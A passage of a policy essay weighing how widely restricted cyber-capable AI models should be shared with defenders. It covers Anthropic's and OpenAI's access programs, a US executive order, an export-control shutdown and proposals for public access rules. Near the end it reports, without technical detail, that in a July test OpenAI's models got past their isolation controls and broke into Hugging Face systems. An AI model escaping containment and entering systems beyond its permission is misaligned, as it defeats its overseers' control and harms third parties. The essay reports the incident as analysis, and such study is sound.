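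The order of access can matter less when an early recipient protects many others. Sophos, a security company that joined both Glasswing and OpenAI's partner program, defends more than 625,000 organisations. If it uses its findings to protect them better, a small customer benefits long before it would have got access itself. Admitting such a company early adds the leak risk of only one recipient, though that risk may be well above average because the company is a valuable target. The company cannot repair its customers' pump controllers, however, so operators with unusual equipment may still need their own access.

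Late recipients can still be quick and capable. In November, invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that signageOS, whose software manages more than 180,000 public screens and other devices, had joined Anthropic's verification program. The company already had outside security certifications and yearly penetration tests, and it uses Mythos to check new releases before deploying them. An attack on its systems could put false warnings on screens in many places, as a breach of another supplier did at Los Angeles bus stops in 2025. That would be dangerous, but less so than a power cut, so the company was a reasonable candidate for a later group.

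Even the organisations that join a verification program late have applied and passed its checks. A rural utility with no security staff may never apply, in which case staged widening will not reach it unless the developer seeks it out or someone else uses the model on its behalf.

### Did either approach work better in 2026?

Anthropic has published counts of 129,000 vulnerabilities from its Glasswing partners and about 5,500 found by October in its own scans of open-source code, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the combined total, and that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations.

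Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. That would be about right if all 200 or so members had found similar numbers, but the 33 that answered its survey may have been the most active.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 organisations and workspaces approved for Trusted Access by September, roughly ten times Glasswing's membership in June. OpenAI also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, which it aimed for defenders to use within six months, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments and others with few resources. It has not published a count of the flaws these organisations found and fixed. In April it credited its scanning tool, Codex Security, with contributing to over 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws, but that tool was separate from Trusted Access, so the figure is weak evidence of the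 effect of admitting more people.

These totals do not show which approach was better. Mythos Preview was stronger than the models most of OpenAI's members used in April, so Anthropic might have had more findings under any admission policy. Its first partners also owned unusually large amounts of code and employed many engineers to repair it. The safeguards differed too, and the two companies counted different things. Several organisations, including Sophos and ENISA, had access to both companies' models, so even if one could count the attacks they prevented, it would be hard to tell which program was responsible.

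The leak record does not settle the question either. The best-known unauthorised use of a restricted model in 2026 came through a contractor that Anthropic would probably have hired whether access started narrow or broad. No Glasswing partner is known to have caused a leak, but this does not prove that a short list was necessary, because a longer one might also have avoided leaks.

The companies' choices are more informative. Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants within six months, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at its September launch. Both now give many defenders moderate access and reserve the least restricted access for a few. They may have converged because each learned from experience, but customers' demands and government pressure could also explain it.

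A better comparison would be between groups in the same program. Anthropic admitted groups in April, June and October, and could publish how long each took to find and fix flaws of similar severity and to install protection against them. The groups would still differ, because Anthropic chose the earliest members for their importance. When it has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could randomly choose which of several similar applicants to admit first. It could then compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups had removed by the same date.

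## Who should decide how wide access goes?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of their recipients themselves in 2026, but the US government intervened several times. In late April the White House opposed enlarging Glasswing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that offers officials early access to new models and a part in choosing who gets them next. Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

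### The White House's objection in April

Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration objected partly because it feared misuse, especially after the unauthorised access earlier that month. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the AI adviser David Sacks was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

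Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Neither side appears to have published figures. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice the number the White House had opposed, so either capacity was less scarce than officials feared or it had grown by then.

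Whether the security objection was sound depends on who the 70 additional recipients were. In the worked example, going from 50 to 120 recipients shortens the expected window from 6.7 to 5.1 months. If a few recipients provide most of the benefit, the larger program achieves slightly less (27.5 months of the best recipient's work instead of 30.0). If all are equally useful, it achieves much more (614 recipient-months instead of 334).

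The government raised the computing objection because it was one of Anthropic's users and wanted the company to keep others out so that its own service would not suffer. That objection had nothing to do with leaks. The NSA, one of the agencies using the model, reportedly uses it to attack foreign networks as well as to protect American ones. An agency that attacks networks can benefit when flaws go unfixed, so its interests may conflict with those of the defenders waiting for access.

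The government was also divided about Anthropic itself. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A judge blocked the designation in March. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview while drafting a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models despite the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. Other agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions.

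### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process for new models:

1. Officials develop a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
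3. The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, under rules on confidentiality and security.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30-day review is voluntary for developers, though Broadband Breakfast described it as a requirement. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A developer may still find it hard to refuse a government that is also a customer and has other legal powers. Daniel Castro, the think-tank president, warned that a future administration could turn the same system into a compulsory approval process.

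The order also directs CISA, the US cyber agency, to help defenders with few resources get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These defenders include state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the flaws found and decide which to fix first. If it works, the clearinghouse could reduce the duplicate reports that already burden open-source maintainers, and so make each additional recipient of model access more useful.

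### Is a 30-day early look worth the time?

While the government has the model to itself, other defenders are waiting and rival developers are catching up. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much would be lost under each period. It assumes that the window would close naturally nine months after the government gets the model, that 50 other recipients join when the government's early look ends, and that the government is as likely to leak as any of them.

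| Length of the early look | Expected window left for the other 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months |
| 14 days | 6.4 months |
| 30 days | 6.0 months |
| 90 days | 4.6 months |

If the government had thirty days alone, the 50 recipients would lose about a tenth of their expected time, or roughly 33 recipient-months in total. To make up for that, the government would have to achieve as much in that month as 33 average recipients do in a month.

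It might do this by improving the choice of partners. In the unequal case, the best 50 candidates achieve about three times as much as 50 picked at random, and agencies that oversee power, water or banking may know which companies many others depend on. The early look could also reveal a danger that the developer's own tests missed. Other defenders wouldn't wait any longer for access if the developer would have spent the month testing anyway. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private companies before releasing the model.

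Finding flaws during the month is less valuable because the government cannot repair most of the software involved. Amy Robertson, an engineer at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that 30 days might be enough to find some of the worst problems but not for defenders to respond to them. The part of the order that creates the early look also does not require the government to tell software makers what it finds. If the NSA kept a flaw secret for its own operations, the maker would lose a month and might get nothing in return.

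### How the order has worked since

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the tests and the process. Semafor reported that the White House said in August it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones.

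Semafor's columnist defended some of the secrecy. In his view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the process mainly gives the government a head start, including for its own offensive operations. That is a good reason to keep the tests classified, since a published test could show attackers which abilities to build. But it does not justify hiding how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, because a water company, for example, can learn whether it qualifies without seeing the test questions.

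Four months after Trump signed the order, there were still no public criteria for trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article also objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners based on what each organisation does. The centres already work for the agencies involved and take no money from the developers, but their review would add time.

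There appears to be no public account of which models, if any, the government has examined for the 30 days, or which partners it has helped choose. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the early look has improved defence or only delayed other recipients.

### The June shutdown

The government was able to restrict access without the executive order. On 12 June it used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Presumably it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

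The letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards, though Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Moon, officials were also reportedly concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That would be a more serious leak than the forum group's use of Mythos Preview, but neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed it.

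About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners". Semafor put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government withdrew the remaining restrictions at the end of June. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that both models would return to their users. For a few days, the government had in effect decided which defenders could use Mythos 5, without the public criteria or the process that it had promised to design in its own order.

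The immediate harm to defenders was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order came, so few security teams could have built their work around it. Glasswing's members could still use Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The shutdown lasted 18 days, so the 200 members lost at most about 120 recipient-months of access to Mythos 5. The actual loss was smaller because some members got the model back early.

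A longer ban could do much more damage, because rivals keep improving while defenders wait. It would also leave recipients with unfinished work. For example, a software maker might have a list of suspected flaws but no model to check whether its repairs worked. A recipient can protect itself by arranging access to a second developer's model, but this costs money and creates another set of accounts for attackers to steal.

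An order aimed at specific accounts would have done less harm than one aimed at a model. If officials knew which users had links to China, Anthropic could have suspended only those users. The nationality rule instead encouraged companies to check their users' citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for these checks. The checks could let a developer obey a similar order without shutting down completely, but a bank might then have to take its foreign engineers off urgent repairs.

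Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law by Congress, with clear rules and technical evidence. It objected to withdrawing a model over one narrow weakness when hundreds of millions of people used it, and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to argue this, but because the letter gave no explanation, outsiders had little basis for judging the government's case.

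### Which governments got access?

CISA, which helps banks, power companies and other operators defend themselves, was among those that got access late. In April it had no access to Mythos Preview, although the NSA was using the model and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities. It is unclear why access did not follow, but the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce and its acting director said resources were limited.

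CISA gained full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, according to two people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was about nine weeks after Glasswing's launch, nearly a quarter of the way through a nine-month window. Even then, the White House's cyber office had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model. Reuters' *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* cites three people who said CISA was searching government code with Mythos by early July. Two of them said the search had already found many flaws. The number and severity of these flaws are not public.

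The delay was harmful because CISA can warn organisations that will never use the model themselves. A developer or government that wanted to protect small operators therefore had good reason to make CISA one of the first to get access, though the agency also needed staff and instructions.

Even agencies that had access could lose it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported on 23 June that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had extended to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A private company working on a Pentagon contract could also have lost access in the dispute.

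Foreign governments depend on both American companies and the American government for access. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and NATO joined Glasswing in June, two months after the first partners. OpenAI supplies its cyber models to NATO and several European agencies for authorised defensive work, such as checking software and investigating suspicious activity. It says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Ukraine's digital ministry also uses OpenAI's Daybreak program to protect civilian infrastructure.

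These recipients' work has led to fixes that help people in other countries. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to find six flaws in RouterOS, the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik released fixes that its customers in any country can install. ENISA and the EU's own emergency team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects and sent the maintainers unusually good findings. The maintainers had assessed 88 of them and confirmed 95% of those. These examples show that leaving out a foreign agency can also leave Americans less protected, but OpenAI chose them to promote its program, so they don't show what a typical agency achieves.

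An American official may still give foreigners' safety less weight than Americans'. In the worked example, a candidate for a program of 50 has to add at least 0.4% to the program's monthly output to justify the leak risk. If officials counted only half of a foreign agency's benefit, they would require the agency to add at least 0.8%. They would then turn away foreign agencies that would add between 0.4% and 0.8%, even though admitting them would be worth the risk for the world as a whole.

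The June order covered all foreigners, including allies, which showed European agencies how easily they could lose access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how access to frontier models was becoming a security matter and calls politics in Washington volatile. A foreign government can reduce the risk of losing access by using several American developers, but one export order could cover them all. It could also run an open-weight model itself, though that model will be months behind the frontier.

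### Developer, government or public process?

A developer knows the model best, can see how recipients use it, and can admit, restrict or suspend an account within hours. But it gains from serving large customers and from publicity about a restricted model, and it loses little more than a sale when it turns away a small utility company.

If a recipient leaks, the developer may lose its reputation and some business, but most of the harm falls on people whose software still has flaws. Excluding an organisation that needed access harms that organisation and those it serves. In November, for example, some security researchers complained that the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

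Developers can help some of the people they don't give access to. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the core of Linux and preparing patches for 948 potential issues, which should help Linux users who have no access to its cyber models. Its $1 billion subsidy for defenders with few resources may help others. But OpenAI makes these choices itself and can change them without consulting the people who depend on them.

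A government can set one rule for every developer, which matters because the least careful developer can end defenders' head start. Officials may also have secret information about attackers, and they can prosecute people who misuse a model. But they are likely to be too cautious about adding recipients, since a leak would make headlines, while an attack that wider access could have prevented might never be traced to their refusal. The government also uses the models itself and has its own interests, and its decisions can get caught up in unrelated disputes, as happened with Anthropic.

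In a government-run system, the public again bears most of the harm from a leak. Exclusion harms the organisations left off the list, and foreign ones cannot vote out the officials responsible. The developer also loses customers it was willing to serve.

Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast proposed another arrangement in a paper for Aspen Digital, a technology policy program. They compare early access to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and giving its owner time to fix it. Researchers once published flaws without warning, and companies sometimes denied them or threatened the researchers. Over many years, coordinating bodies such as CERT/CC helped turn disclosure into a set of public standards. Garg and his colleagues want a similar process for what they call "Responsible Advanced Access". It would have to settle five matters:

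- who is eligible and how they apply, with priority based on risk;
- what recipients must do, such as protecting their access and sharing what they learn;
- in what order groups join, so that repairs can start before access spreads;
- who brings companies and agencies together, perhaps through existing advisory bodies;
- what counts as misuse, who enforces the rules and what the penalties are.

Garg and his colleagues believe that developers acting alone will overlook important systems, because no company knows all the equipment that power, telecom and financial firms use. They also warn that giving a model to one company but not its competitor can distort the market. For example, an internet provider that could advertise security checks its rival was unable to buy might win customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Comcast has an interest here, since it runs networks that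 would probably qualify under criteria like these.

A public process would give the people who bear the harm from leaks or exclusion a say in the rules beforehand, though it would not remove that harm. A rejected applicant could see which condition it had failed and try to meet it. Recipients would know the penalty for carelessness in advance, which might lower the leak rate. Garg and his colleagues also ask who should pay. They regard securing infrastructure as a public service and note that governments have sometimes funded repairs after vulnerability disclosures. Without such funding, a small utility could qualify for access but be unable to use it.

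| Who decides | Who bears the cost of a leak | Who bears the cost of exclusion | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Users of unpatched software; the developer loses some trust and business | Rejected defenders and the people they serve | Favouring large customers |
| Government | Users of unpatched software; officials may take the blame | Rejected defenders, especially abroad; the developer loses sales | Too few recipients, or too much priority for its own use |
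| Public process | Users of unpatched software; careless recipients face agreed penalties | Rejected defenders, unless public money helps them | Deciding too slowly |

The main objection to a public process is that it may be too slow. Vulnerability disclosure took years to become standard practice, while an exclusive window may last nine months. If advisory bodies debated each candidate, the window could close before they agreed. But a public body could write the rules between releases, and developers could apply them to each new model within days. Published rules would also help impostors prepare applications, so the body could keep some fraud checks secret while disclosing who is eligible.

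Anthropic and OpenAI both now publish conditions that defenders can try to meet to get access. Each company wrote its own conditions, and neither has to apply the other's. A defender that one company rejects may therefore get access from the other, which reduces the harm from a mistaken refusal but also gives an impostor a second chance.

### OpenAI's proposals for shared responsibility

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for how governments and AI companies can strengthen defenders before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, and for more investment to fix old software and weak login controls.

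The blueprint is based partly on OpenAI's own failure. During a test in July, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concludes that the whole industry needs stronger standards. The incident is also a reason not to let developers judge their own security, since OpenAI itself was running the controls that failed.

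Compulsory security standards would reduce leaks whichever of the three decision-makers is chosen. In the worked example, halving every leak rate, including the developer's, would lengthen the expected window for 200 recipients from 3.9 to 5.7 months. The standards would do less for a small operator that could not afford to meet them, and might exclude it altogether. The investment in neglected systems that OpenAI calls for could offset this if the money reached such operators before the rules took effect.

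An earlier OpenAI blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, become the main federal body for frontier AI safety. CAISI would be a better judge of access than the NSA in one respect, because it does not attack foreign networks and so has no use for unfixed flaws. It would still need the NSA's knowledge of what hostile states can do. OpenAI has a stake in who regulates it, however, and companies might find a civilian testing centre easier to work with than an intelligence agency.

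The three approaches can be combined, since setting the rules and running the accounts are separate jobs. A civilian body such as NIST could publish the criteria after consulting defenders, and developers could admit applicants and watch for misuse, because they hold the logs. The government could keep a power to suspend access in an emergency, provided it named the accounts or activity concerned and gave its reasons to an independent reviewer. If officials had used this kind of power on 12 June, Anthropic might have been able to close a few accounts that evening and leave the models running for other defenders.
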